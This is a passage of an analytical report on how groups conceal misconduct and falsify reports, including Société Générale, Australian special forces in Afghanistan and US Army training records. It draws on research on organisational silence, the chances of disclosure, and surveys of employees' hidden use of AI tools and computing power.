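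The fraud came to light through eight invented trades that Kerviel had left in the books at the end of 2007. A risk check picked them up on 7 January 2008. The employee who asked him about them later admitted that she hadn't understood his answer, but the alert closed after he cancelled the trades. A week later, accountants working out how much capital the bank had to hold found the same trades in older data. Kerviel falsely told them that another accounting team had approved the way he had recorded the trades. When the accountants kept asking, he named a different trading partner and forged an email from it. On Saturday 19 January the bank contacted that partner and discovered that the trades did not exist.

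The inquiry did not decide whether Kerviel had acted alone. His trading assistant, who belonged to a separate department and was meant to provide a first check on him, had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. On the last day of 2007 the assistant sent him an email whose subject line gave a figure close to his secret profit for the year. The inquiry treated this as a sign of collusion but left the question to the courts, because the criminal case prevented it from questioning the assistant.

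The bank's investigation was more definite about Kerviel's managers. It found that none of them knew about the fraud, though they had supervised him badly. For over two months in early 2007 Kerviel had no direct manager, and in March he approved his own main results. He always maintained that his superiors knew. A later report, described by Mediapart, found it barely plausible that his direct superior didn't know, given the number of alerts in 2007. The bank's finding deserves some caution, because the bank was investigating its own managers while presenting itself as the victim. But it is possible that the direct manager didn't know, since he was new to trading and did not look at the list of his traders' daily deals.

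### Operational reports from Afghanistan

In March 2016 the head of the Australian Army asked for an inquiry into rumours about special forces in Afghanistan. The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF), an independent official, appointed Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, to lead it. IGADF's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020) found credible information that soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people, most of them prisoners, in 23 incidents, and that 25 Australian personnel had taken part. "Credible information" is a lower standard than proof, and the inquiry had no power to find anyone guilty. It recommended that the police investigate 19 people.

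Soldiers hid the killings with falsified records. Some patrols carried "throwdowns", such as pistols, radios and grenades, to place beside a body before photographing it so that the dead person would look like a legitimate target. The inquiry thought this practice had probably begun as a way to avoid questions when a man who had been lawfully shot dead turned out to be unarmed. In some cases a patrol commander told a junior soldier to shoot a prisoner, and the patrol then agreed on a cover story for the official report.

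Headquarters staff made these accounts more convincing without knowing what the accounts concealed. They routinely embellished reports, including those of lawful operations, with stock phrases that showed compliance with the rules of engagement and would not attract questions from above. Legal officers explained what a report needed to say. Patrol commanders therefore learned how to describe an incident so that nobody would investigate it, and senior headquarters got a misleading picture of operations in general.

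The inquiry placed responsibility overwhelmingly on a few patrol commanders, who were corporals and sergeants. It found no evidence that any commander above them knew of the killings or was recklessly indifferent to them. By late 2012 or 2013, some officers immediately above the patrols suspected that soldiers carried throwdowns, but thought this was to avoid awkward questions about lawful shootings. Higher headquarters tried to establish the facts when allegations reached them. The inquiry blamed their failure on lies from those who knew the truth and on resistance from officers in between.

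This was the most disputed finding. Pearls and Irritations' *The importance of the Brereton report on our alleged war crimes* asks whether the report is a whitewash of the higher command. The Strategist argues that soldiers in the field learned from sanitised reports that distortion was normal, and that special forces command and its lawyers had obstructed most of the earlier investigations. The inquiry's own account supports much of this criticism. The inquiry held commanders morally responsible for what happened under them and said that they had contributed to it by tidying up reports and not challenging what soldiers told them. The finding of "no evidence" is also weaker than it sounds, because the inquiry admitted that witnesses had concealed some matters from it.

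Almost all the incidents took place between 2009 and 2013, and they stayed concealed for years. Afghans had complained at the time, but officers tended to dismiss their complaints as insurgent propaganda or attempts to get compensation. The officers who made the first assessments generally looked for evidence to refute a complaint. The rumours reached the top of the army only after the special forces commander hired a sociologist to study the organisation's culture and some of its members told the sociologist about them.

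### Comparing the cases

| Case | Main reporting failures | Who took part | Pressure from targets | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes, 1971–72 | Invented enemy fire and altered targets | A general, his staff, a wing's commanders, crews and analysts | No numerical target, but superiors urged boldness | The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to a similar raid in January 1972 |
| Veterans' hospitals, to 2014 | Patients missing from the official list, false appointment dates | Schedulers and managers at many hospitals | A 14-day target, linked to managers' appraisals | 18 Inspector General reports since 2005 |
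| Société Générale, 2005–08 | Invented trades, forged emails, false explanations, a false assurance of approval | One trader, possibly with an assistant | Profits raised his bonus | 74 alerts and two letters from Eurex |
| Afghanistan, mostly 2009–13 | Planted weapons, cover stories, embellished reports, silence | A few patrol commanders and their subordinates | Informal rivalry between patrols over enemy killed | Complaints from Afghans |

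Falsified records appear in all four cases. Direct lies to investigators or control staff are well documented only at Société Générale and in Afghanistan, and Lavelle's officers admitted what they had done as soon as someone asked. In each case the people making the false entries knew what the reader wanted to see. The Air Force analysts had to show a reaction, the schedulers a short wait, Kerviel a balanced position and the patrols a weapon. A check that always looks for the same thing is easy to satisfy once people know what that thing is.

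Many people who passed on false information didn't know it was false. Staff officers in Afghanistan wrote up invented accounts in good faith, and Kerviel's explanations became more believable when another department repeated them. The number of people who handled a false report is therefore a poor guide to how many lied.

Three of the four cases involved groups, and in all three the exposure began when people inside the organisation talked. Kerviel had at most one accomplice, and a capital calculation exposed him. This suggests that a larger group is more likely to include someone who will report the misconduct, although an outside technician finally found the dish on the Manchester.

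The evidence that targets encouraged false reporting is strong only for the hospitals, where managers' pay depended partly on figures they could not honestly achieve. Kerviel's bonus for 2006 was €60,000. He asked for €600,000 for 2007 and got half, according to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*, so he stood to gain. But most of his secret profits never appeared in his official results, and a bonus doesn't explain why he hid them. In Afghanistan, the inquiry considered the wish to outscore other patrols one of several likely motives, but did not describe outscoring them as an official target.

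Every case had some earlier warning. At Société Générale and in Afghanistan, the people who received a warning asked the person under suspicion about it and accepted the answer, much as the Manchester's captain did with her command master chief. More reporting would not have helped in Lavelle's case, because his superiors already had accurate summaries of his later strikes and raised no objection until the sergeant's letter arrived.

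### The cases nobody discovered

All of this evidence comes from concealment that failed. Researchers can't study a hidden list that nobody found or a trader who closed his positions before anyone noticed, and such cases may differ from the known ones in important ways. If Kerviel had stopped at the end of 2007, when his index positions were closed and he was €1.5 billion ahead, there might have been no inquiry. The evidence probably under-represents small groups, brief episodes and schemes that did no visible harm.

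The Australian inquiry had this difficulty even in its own investigation. It found a consistent pattern of misconduct in parts of the Special Air Service Regiment but not in the 2nd Commando Regiment. It attributed the difference to officers' firmer control of the commando regiment, but could not rule out that it had been less successful in getting the commandos to talk.

Selection also makes missed warnings look like stronger evidence than they were. Investigators who know a fraud took place can search the files for every odd entry that preceded it. Of the 74 alerts about Kerviel, 10 had no established link to the fraud, and the inquiry didn't report how many similar alerts the same staff raised about honest traders. Without that number, readers can't tell how suspicious an alert should have seemed at the time.

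Two of the organisations looked beyond the people already under suspicion. Société Générale examined 315 other staff whose trading or behaviour matched certain warning signs and found no similar fraud, but it searched only for the techniques Kerviel had used. The veterans' department questioned schedulers across the country, whether or not anyone had complained about their hospital. Its 13% is the only figure from the four cases that resembles a rate, and it is probably too low because it counts only schedulers willing to tell their employer about the instructions they had received.

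## Why groups keep quiet and false reports become routine

Inquiries can usually establish who entered a false figure and when, but they are less good at explaining why dozens of otherwise honest people went along with it. Several lines of research in armies, offices and laboratories offer explanations, though none of this research concerns AI systems.

### More work than there are days

Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, argue that the US Army made false reporting routine by demanding more than its units could do. Both are former Army officers who taught at the Army War College. They spoke with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains and majors at several bases, Pentagon staff officers, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

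They started from a 2002 study by Wong, which added up all the training that higher headquarters required of a company commander, who leads one of the Army's smaller units. The training required 297 days, but the commander had only 256 available. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general examined companies at 16 locations and found none where they could complete everything the Army required in its deployment cycle.

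Commanders could rarely report that they had fallen short, so they did some tasks properly and reported the rest as done. One captain described nine-man squads in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that every member had a certificate. Another reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, knowing they would break down if he was ordered to move them. A third had the platoons gather round their radios, told them "Don't touch girls", and counted that as the quarterly training on sexual assault.

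The people who received these reports often knew they were unreliable. Staff officers in the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they did not trust the compliance data, and one admitted submitting inaccurate figures in an earlier post. False figures may not deceive officers who already distrust them, but the Army also uses such figures to answer questions from Congress, whose members may believe them.

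Wong and Gerras explain the officers' lack of discomfort by "ethical fading", the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick's term for when a person stops seeing a decision as a moral one. Euphemisms such as "checking the box" contribute to it, as do repetition and distance. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for a counselling session that never took place, but much less so after signing many such forms. Wong and Gerras also thought that most officers would hate to lie to a superior's face about a unit's training but would find it easier to tick a box on a checklist.

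Officers also had excuses, most commonly that the requirement was stupid. Others said they were protecting their soldiers. One captain falsified a report on a possible brain injury by changing how far someone had stood from an explosion, so that his superiors would not evacuate a lieutenant and leave the platoon without a leader. This was a medical record, which matters much more than a pointless online course. Officers also disagreed about what was trivial. Some thought it acceptable not to report a gun fired by accident, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline.

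The paper called on senior officers to admit openly that they too had lived with this dishonesty. It proposed that a central authority weigh all the Army's requirements against the time available, and that the Army check minor matters by sampling or audit instead of asking for an officer's signature. It also urged leaders to accept an honest report of 85%.

### How far the Army study can be trusted

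The study made an immediate impression. War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves* called it "devastating", and Allen, a War College colleague, wrote in his commentary *Army's paradox* that, according to the study, the number of requirements drives the falsification. The discussions support a weaker claim. Wong and Gerras drew no random sample and counted nothing, so they cannot say what share of officers lie or how often, although they write as if nearly all do. In a group, one confession can prompt another, and the best stories are the most likely to be published.

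The discussions often began with firm denials, and hints of something else usually took about 20 minutes to emerge. A short survey might have recorded only the denials.

Excessive demands may not fully explain the false reports, because officers also lied about things they could have done. They invented dates for quarterly counselling sessions, and some reported visits to soldiers' homes that they had skipped because they found them awkward. Competition for promotion may explain part of this. One officer said that a commander who truthfully reported 85% would look like the only one in the Army to have failed. Lighter demands would make the truth less embarrassing, but officers would still have an incentive to look as good as everyone else.

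The Army has since reduced these requirements. The U.S. Army's *Army secretary releases reduction requirement memos to improve readiness* describes directives that dropped several of them in 2018, and Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the Army's chief of staff ordered about 350 hours of annual online training cut in 2024. The U.S. Army's *Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness* (2025) announced that mandatory training tasks would fall from 24 to 17. The Army presented this as a way to free time for combat training, so the change can't simply be attributed to Wong and Gerras's work.

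The Army also cut back its online cybersecurity course, which soldiers now have to take only once every five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Commanders now responsible for cybersecurity training after Army cuts online course requirement* (2026). A senior official said the Army had found that annual training produced no better results than less burdensome ways of raising awareness. That finding supports the officers who thought some requirements were pointless. But the training may also have shown no advantage because many soldiers never really took the course, if squads completed it in the way the captain described. None of these cuts shows whether officers now report honestly on the tasks that remain.

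### Keeping bad news to oneself

Impossible demands help to explain why people file false reports, but not why the engineer at Pellworth, who noticed the K4 job and had no form to fill in, still said nothing. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called people's reluctance to pass on unwelcome news the "MUM effect". In *Organizational silence* (2000), Morrison and Milliken applied a similar idea to whole organisations, arguing that employees can come to withhold information collectively.

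Their explanation depends on what employees believe will happen if they speak up. According to NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, a summary of the research, employees tend to think that speaking up would bring trouble and change nothing. Either belief is enough to keep someone quiet. Employees can pick up these beliefs by talking to each other or seeing one complaint go badly, without ever speaking up themselves. Managers then hear few complaints and may assume all is well, so they have no reason to do anything that would change their employees' minds.

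Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) stress in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* that staying quiet can be sensible for an employee who expects a manager to retaliate. Of the 40 full-time employees they interviewed from various industries, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. NYU Stern cites a magazine survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of the lowest-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to speak openly.

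These figures show that silence is common, but not that people commonly hide violations. The concern might be a colleague's poor work or a manager's bad plan, and the 85% is 34 of 40 people who recalled at least one occasion in their whole working lives. The research also covers people who say nothing, rather than people who lie when asked. Someone who is afraid to raise a problem might still answer truthfully when the head of security asks about it directly, so a false denial needs a further explanation.

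### How newcomers learn the practice

New members often don't interrupt a dishonest routine, even though they are not yet used to it. The management researchers Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand proposed an explanation in 2003. In their account, a dishonest act that works once becomes part of the normal procedure, and the group develops excuses for it. Newcomers then learn the practice and the excuses together, usually from people whose approval they need.

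Ashforth and Anand describe several ways a group draws a person in. It may reward him for going along, so that he comes to see the practice more favourably. It may start him on something minor and lead him by small steps to worse things. He may also do something wrong to get out of a difficulty, then find he has too much to lose by objecting. The Manchester's chiefs arguably put themselves in that position when they paid their share of the bill.

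One officer's story in Wong and Gerras shows the process at an early stage. As a new platoon leader, he found his platoon sergeant printing training certificates with other people's names on them. When he asked what was going on, the sergeant replied, "Mandatory training!" The lieutenant outranked the sergeant but knew much less about how the platoon worked. Objecting would mean challenging an experienced subordinate over something everyone seemed to accept, but letting it pass would make him partly responsible for the false certificates.

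This theory fits many known scandals, but it was easy to make it fit because researchers look for examples in scandals. We can't tell from it how many newcomers refuse, ask for a transfer or report what they have seen. Lonnie Franks, the intelligence sergeant in the Lavelle affair, went along at first and then reported the practice.

A new employee who sees a team run an unapproved AI model every night may conclude that this is how the company works and say nothing. His silence would protect the team just as well as if he were deliberately covering for it.

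### Secret projects that paid off

Some people hide their work because they think it will help the organisation. Researchers use the term "bootlegging" for employees pursuing an idea they hope the company can use, without official support and usually out of sight of senior managers. Criscuolo and ter Wal give the Post-it note as an example. In 1968 an employee discovered a glue that did not stick properly, and the company abandoned the project. He kept working on it in secret, and six years later he and a colleague thought of using it for sticky notes.

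Criscuolo, Salter and ter Wal (2014), in *Going Underground*, studied unofficial projects at a large technology company they call Neptune. The company gave its researchers no free time for their own projects and required them to account for their hours in formal work plans, which managers audited. The authors interviewed 35 people, then anonymously surveyed the company's 600 senior scientists and engineers and received 238 usable replies. Respondents had spent an average of 14% of their time on unofficial projects three years before the survey.

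Researchers who spent more time on such projects tended to do better. Each year a committee of managers rated the researchers on their contributions to new products and processes, and 24% of the sample had the top rating. Researchers who spent 23% of their time on bootlegging were 17% more likely to have that rating than those who spent 14%. The authors suggest that secrecy gave people room to explore and let them delay having their ideas judged until they had evidence. In one case, managers dismissed a product because they were sure consumers would hate it. Two researchers made some by hand and gave it to ten people nearby, and nine loved it.

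The benefit appeared only in units that already had a strong record of innovation and in units where bootlegging was common. Partway through the study, Neptune tightened its control over early-stage projects. Average bootlegging fell, and people who increased theirs were less likely to get the top rating.

The study is weaker evidence that Neptune itself gained. Managers rated researchers against one another and could give the top rating only to a fixed share, so one person's top rating left fewer for others. Other things being equal, researchers whose colleagues did more bootlegging were less likely to get the top rating, so bootleggers may have gained partly at their colleagues' expense. The study also covered only one company and had no comparison group when the rules changed. Researchers were not asked what they wrote in their work plans. Some bootleggers may have falsified their hours,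 while others had a sympathetic manager who knew what they were doing.

Even so, the finding is a serious argument against banning every unapproved use of AI. Neptune's audits did not stop its best researchers from working on the side, and some of that work was valuable. A company that treats a harmless experiment as severely as a dangerous one gives staff a reason to hide both. More money for research might not bring all of these projects into the open, because the usual explanation, ambitious goals combined with scarce resources, does not fit every hidden project (de Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann, 2025, *The nature of underground innovation*).

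The argument is weaker for powerful systems. A failed side project at Neptune mostly wasted time and materials, whereas an unreleased AI model with access to customer records could do damage immediately. Bootlegging also works partly by delaying judgement, and a delayed safety review may come too late to prevent harm. A company could instead set aside some compute for unplanned experiments in a sealed test environment and require staff to log what they run. Google and 3M have long given employees time for their own projects. Criscuolo and colleagues wonder whether official permission would take away some of the appeal, but a company may reasonably accept that loss.

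### How long a secret lasts

Even a group determined to keep a secret can fail, because any one member can reveal it. Suppose 17 people share a secret, about as many as on the Manchester, and each has a 3% chance (an invented figure) of disclosing it in any month. The probability that all 17 stay silent for a month is 0.97¹⁷, or about 60%. Over four months there are 17 × 4 = 68 chances for someone to talk, so the probability that nobody does is 0.97⁶⁸, or about 13%. If each person's monthly chance is 1% instead, the four-month probability is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50%.

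| People who know | Monthly chance that each discloses | Secret survives 4 months | Secret survives 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 79% | 48% |
| 6 | 3% | 48% | 11% |
| 17 | 1% | 50% | 13% |
| 17 | 3% | 13% | 0.2% |

The group of six is the size of Pellworth's data team. Small groups keep secrets much better than large ones, and a few people can run an AI model on chips the company already owns. The result also depends heavily on the monthly chance, which nobody knows.

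The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, which is unlikely when everyone would share the punishment. A member who exposes the others also exposes himself, so the same fear keeps all of them quiet. Once discovery looks likely, that fear pushes them to confess, because staying quiet no longer protects them much and the first to confess may get better treatment. Several people may then talk on the same day.

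Suppose instead that half of these groups are tight, with each member having a 0.5% chance of talking in any month, and half are loose, with a chance of 5.5%. The average is still 3%. A tight group has a 71% chance of keeping the secret for four months and a loose one about 2%, so the overall chance is about 37%, compared with 13% when everyone had the same chance of talking. Nearly all the groups that last four months are tight, so a group that has lasted that long has a 69% chance of lasting another four. A secret that has already survived for some time may therefore be safer than the simple calculation implies, and leaders shouldn't be reassured by the thought that somebody would have talked by now.

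### Estimates from real scandals

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the chance of disclosure from three real cases, to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would quickly be exposed. For each case, he took the number of people who might have known and the time until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least half.

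| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated chance of a leak, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

These rates are far below the ones in the example, since 3% a month is about 31% a year. Even at Grimes's highest rate, 17 people would have a 99.9% chance of keeping a secret for four months. But he deliberately overcounted the people who knew each secret. For PRISM, he counted the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. If only 300 knew, the rate would be 100 times higher. Overcounting made his case against giant conspiracies more cautious, but it makes his rates a poor guide to a small group in which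 everyone knows.

The paper also contained a mathematical error. Grimes applied a formula for a constant risk of exposure to groups that shrink as members die or leave. His curves for the probability of exposure in those groups rose and then fell, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Five weeks after the paper, Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) that adds up the changing risk over time, so the curves only rise. His main results stood because they assumed groups of constant size. Another reader objected that three cases, one with a rate more than 50 times the others, could not support a general estimate. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

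Even after the correction, Grimes's formula never allows more than one expected leak per unit of time, however many people are involved. In 2016 he worked in years and calculated that 714,000 drug company employees could hide a cancer cure for 3.17 years before exposure became 95% likely. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), he worked in weeks with almost the same underlying rate and calculated only 45 weeks for about 887,000 drug company employees. Most of that difference comes from the choice of unit. This flaw hardly affects small groups, because their expected number of leaks is far below the limit.

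In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) raises a more basic objection, that Grimes could use only exposed conspiracies. Including those that remain secret would lower the estimated rate, but a more realistic count of the people involved would raise it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Hagen also reports an argument by the philosopher M R. X. Dentith that the people who exposed the three cases were insiders who discovered what others were doing, rather than conspirators themselves. On that view, the number of people well placed to notice matters as much as the number taking part.

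Hagen points out that a leak doesn't always expose a secret. Before Edward Snowden revealed PRISM in 2013, a telephone company technician and two agency employees had already disclosed related surveillance, with little effect. Snowden had documents to prove his claims. If each of the 17 people in the example has a 3% chance of speaking up in any month, but listeners believe only one report in three, each person's monthly chance of exposing the secret falls to 1%. The probability that the secret lasts four months then rises from 13% to 50%.

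## Hidden use of AI tools and computing power outside AI companies

Surveys provide most of the direct evidence about hidden AI use at work. Since late 2024, researchers and software companies have asked tens of thousands of employees whether they use AI tools against the rules or without telling anyone, and many say they do. The questions are about each person's own use, so the answers reveal much more about shadow AI than about teams that hide a system together.

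### What the surveys asked

The largest of these surveys, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2025), covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to the school's *Media and Events* page. Among employees who use AI, 57% admitted they had not been open about how they used it, for example by presenting its output as their own or avoiding saying that they had used it. Some 56% had used an AI tool at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

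These percentages include people who answered "rarely", so an employee who once kept quiet about using ChatGPT counts the same as one who hides it every day. But KPMG warns that people may have understated their misuse even in an anonymous survey.

PagerDuty (2026) published a more recent survey in June 2026. The company sells software for managing IT incidents, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to technology that employers don't control. Wakefield Research polled 1,250 office professionals outside IT in Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, all at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Two-thirds (66%) had used AI tools at work even though they believed company policy did not permit it. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* gives separate figures of 72% for organisations with at least 1,500 employees and 60% for smaller ones.

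The computer maker Lenovo got a much lower figure, but it asked a different question. In December 2025 and January 2026, it surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that up to a third were using AI without oversight from their IT department. Using AI without that oversight doesn't necessarily break a rule, so the gap between a third and two-thirds doesn't show that either company is wrong, and the two surveys can't be compared to show a trend over time.

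### Using a banned tool, not mentioning AI and lying about it

News reports often describe several kinds of behaviour as secret AI use, including some that break no rule.

| Behaviour | Closest survey result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool the employer bans | 66% of PagerDuty's respondents had used AI they believed was not permitted | Whether they were right about the policy, and whether their managers knew |
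| Using a tool without knowing the rule | 56% of AI users in the KPMG study | Whether the rule allowed it |
| Not mentioning AI use | 38% in the PagerDuty survey had shared AI-assisted work without saying so | Whether the tool was permitted, and whether anyone expected to be told |
| Intending to keep quiet | A third of AI users in the PagerDuty survey would deliberately avoid telling a manager | Whether they would still do so if the manager asked |
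| Lying when asked | None | How common it is |

The last row matters most here because only lying when asked is clearly a false report. Presenting AI output as one's own comes closest, since it can mislead a manager who has asked for original work. But KPMG's figure of 57% combines this with merely avoiding the subject, and someone who has never mentioned using a chatbot might readily admit it if asked.

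Most people may be fairly open about their AI use. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that 94% of US knowledge workers use AI at work and that about three in four talk about it with their manager and colleagues. Atlassian sells workplace software and has its own reasons to promote AI. Its result doesn't contradict the KPMG figure, because an employee can be open about using AI in general and still have kept quiet about using it for one report.

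The KPMG study also asked employees about breaches such as putting sensitive company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools. Among those who said their organisation banned generative AI, 67% admitted to such behaviour, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The study interprets this as a sign that bans may not work. That is possible, but an employer may also have introduced a ban because staff were already uploading confidential files. Part of the gap may also come from the wording, since one question was about breaking policies, which is difficult to do where none exist.

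### Why employees hide it

When PagerDuty's respondents explained why they kept their AI use private, about 30% cited restrictive policies or worry about how colleagues would react, and 29% cited uncertainty about the rules. An employee who is unsure of the rules might ask about them if it were safe to do so, but one who knows that AI use is banned has little reason to ask. In The Star's *Employees are sneaking AI into work, even if they're not supposed to*, an office worker gives the usual reason for not asking: "It's easier to get forgiveness than permission."

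In the PagerDuty survey, 72% of respondents also thought they understood how to use AI for their job better than the team responsible for managing it, and 81% believed their company's leaders operated under different standards. An employee who thinks executives ignore the policy may see his own breach as normal, even if he is wrong about them.

Some employees use personal AI tools because they have nothing better. In a survey by the German software firm Software AG, reported by The Star, half of knowledge workers used personal AI tools at work, and some of them said their employer provided none. Fear of falling behind may add to the pressure to use AI. In the KPMG study, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use it. Employees under more strain at work also tended to use AI more carelessly, although the correlation was modest (0.31).

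AI has also made it easier to falsify training records. The Star cites a survey by Moodle, which makes software for online courses, in which 12% of US employees said they had used AI to take an entire mandatory training course for them. An employee with a chatbot doesn't need another person's help, as the US Army squads that relied on their smartest soldier did, but the certificate misleads the employer in the same way.

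### What people lose by admitting it

Employees who expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI are probably right. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report 13 studies covering written communication, data analysis and art, in which participants judged people such as supervisors, subordinates and professors. Participants placed less trust in those who disclosed that they had used AI than in those who did not.

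University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20% less. Frequent users who were very familiar with AI reacted the same way. Across their combined results, Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

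The loss occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Requiring everyone to declare AI use therefore doesn't remove the penalty for those who comply, and people who hide their use avoid it unless someone finds out. Glessmer (2025), an academic who discusses the study, notes that university teachers have many such rules for their students.

In the last five studies, trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Whether a user loses less trust by staying silent therefore depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a designer would lose 20 points of a client's trust by admitting to AI use and 30 by being exposed (both figures are invented). If she says nothing, her expected loss is 30 multiplied by the chance that the client finds out, so she loses less by keeping quiet whenever that chance is below 20/30, or two in three. An employer could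 change the calculation by checking for AI use more often or by reducing the penalty for admitting to it.

Employees who are found out also risk discipline, though it is not always severe. In the PagerDuty survey, 48% of employees caught breaking AI policies faced formal disciplinary action, and more than half received informal guidance.

Other experiments suggest that the penalty for disclosing AI use depends on the setting. Atlassian showed nearly 1,000 US knowledge workers identical work from a hypothetical colleague. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI. But in an experiment with news readers, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that trust fell only when an article explained in detail how AI had contributed. A one-line notice did not reduce trust, although it made readers check sources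 more often. Readers judging an article are in a different position from managers judging an employee, but the result suggests that a brief, routine declaration may reduce trust less than a detailed one.

These experiments help to explain why people don't mention a tool they are allowed to use. They did not test whether people lie to a manager who asks. The penalty may shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, though Schilke and Reimann consider that an open question. Some offices already press staff to use AI. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US defence official says that staff are not allowed to bring in a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once.

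### Mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers

Evidence about hidden use of computing power, as opposed to AI tools, comes from individual cases. Two of the clearest, neither of which involved AI, are cases of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing enormous numbers of calculations. The miner keeps the coins while the owner of the machines pays the costs.

In March 2014 the US National Science Foundation's inspector general (NSF OIG) told Congress that a researcher had mined bitcoin on supercomputers the foundation had funded at two universities. The researcher used over $150,000 worth of computing to produce bitcoin worth between $8,000 and $10,000. The inspector general learned of the mining from reports but did not say who had sent them. The universities said the researcher had worked remotely and may have tried to conceal the mining, for instance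 by reaching one machine through a mirror site in Europe.

The researcher said he had been running tests, much the same excuse that Pellworth's team leader gave for the K4 runs. The excuse is plausible because people do run tests on supercomputers, but neither university had authorised the researcher to run any, so it would not have justified his use even if true. He lost access to every supercomputer the foundation funded, and the foundation suspended him from receiving any government funds.

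The second case took place at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In January 2018 it hired a contractor to archive data and support software, a job that gave him access to its servers and supercomputers. According to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), he altered data on those systems to mine about A$9,400 of cryptocurrency. The police put the cost to CSIRO at A$76,000 or more. CSIRO noticed that something was seriously impairing its systems and called the police, who searched his home in March 2018. He pleaded guilty, and in September 2020 a court sentenced him to 15 months' imprisonment, which he could serve in the community, with 300 hours of community service.

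The computer time taken from the universities was worth at least 15 times what the researcher gained, and CSIRO lost about eight times what its contractor gained. The two costs are not strictly comparable, because the first is the value of the computer time and the second is an estimate of the harm to the systems. But both suggest that a person may take a great deal of computing power for a small reward when someone else is paying for it.

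CSIRO's contractor drew attention by disrupting the machines, but a hidden AI job may not disrupt anything. Pellworth's nightly K4 runs, for example, might not slow anyone else's work. Cryptocurrency mining is also easier to recognise as unauthorised once someone finds it, because a research institute has no obvious reason to do it. Anyone who found the K4 job would still have to check whether the panel had approved it.

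### The Pentagon's order to remove Claude

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense ordered its staff to stop using Claude, an AI model that many of them relied on. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

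CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that a memo of 6 March, signed by the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical national security work that had no workable alternative.

A Reuters report that month, carried by Air Force Times, found a mixed response. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some had gone back to Microsoft Excel for work that Claude had been doing. A Pentagon technologist said others were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

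This was reluctance rather than concealment. The order allowed use to continue during the phase-out, so an analyst who still used Claude in April had permission, even if she was in no hurry to stop. Reuters' sources asked for anonymity because they were not authorised to speak publicly, which doesn't show that their superiors were unaware of the delays. Reporting a system as free of Claude when it was not would have been concealment. The department also required contractors to assess and report their dependence on Anthropic's products, and a contractor who knowingly understated it would have made a false report. Reuters did not describe anyone doing either.

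The 180 days ran out at the beginning of September, before the work was finished. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reports that Michael also said all the work on Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved "months ago". So at least one senior leader knew that the department had missed its deadline and said so publicly.

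On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people familiar with the matter had told the BBC that the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's republication of the story, says the reason for the delay is unclear.

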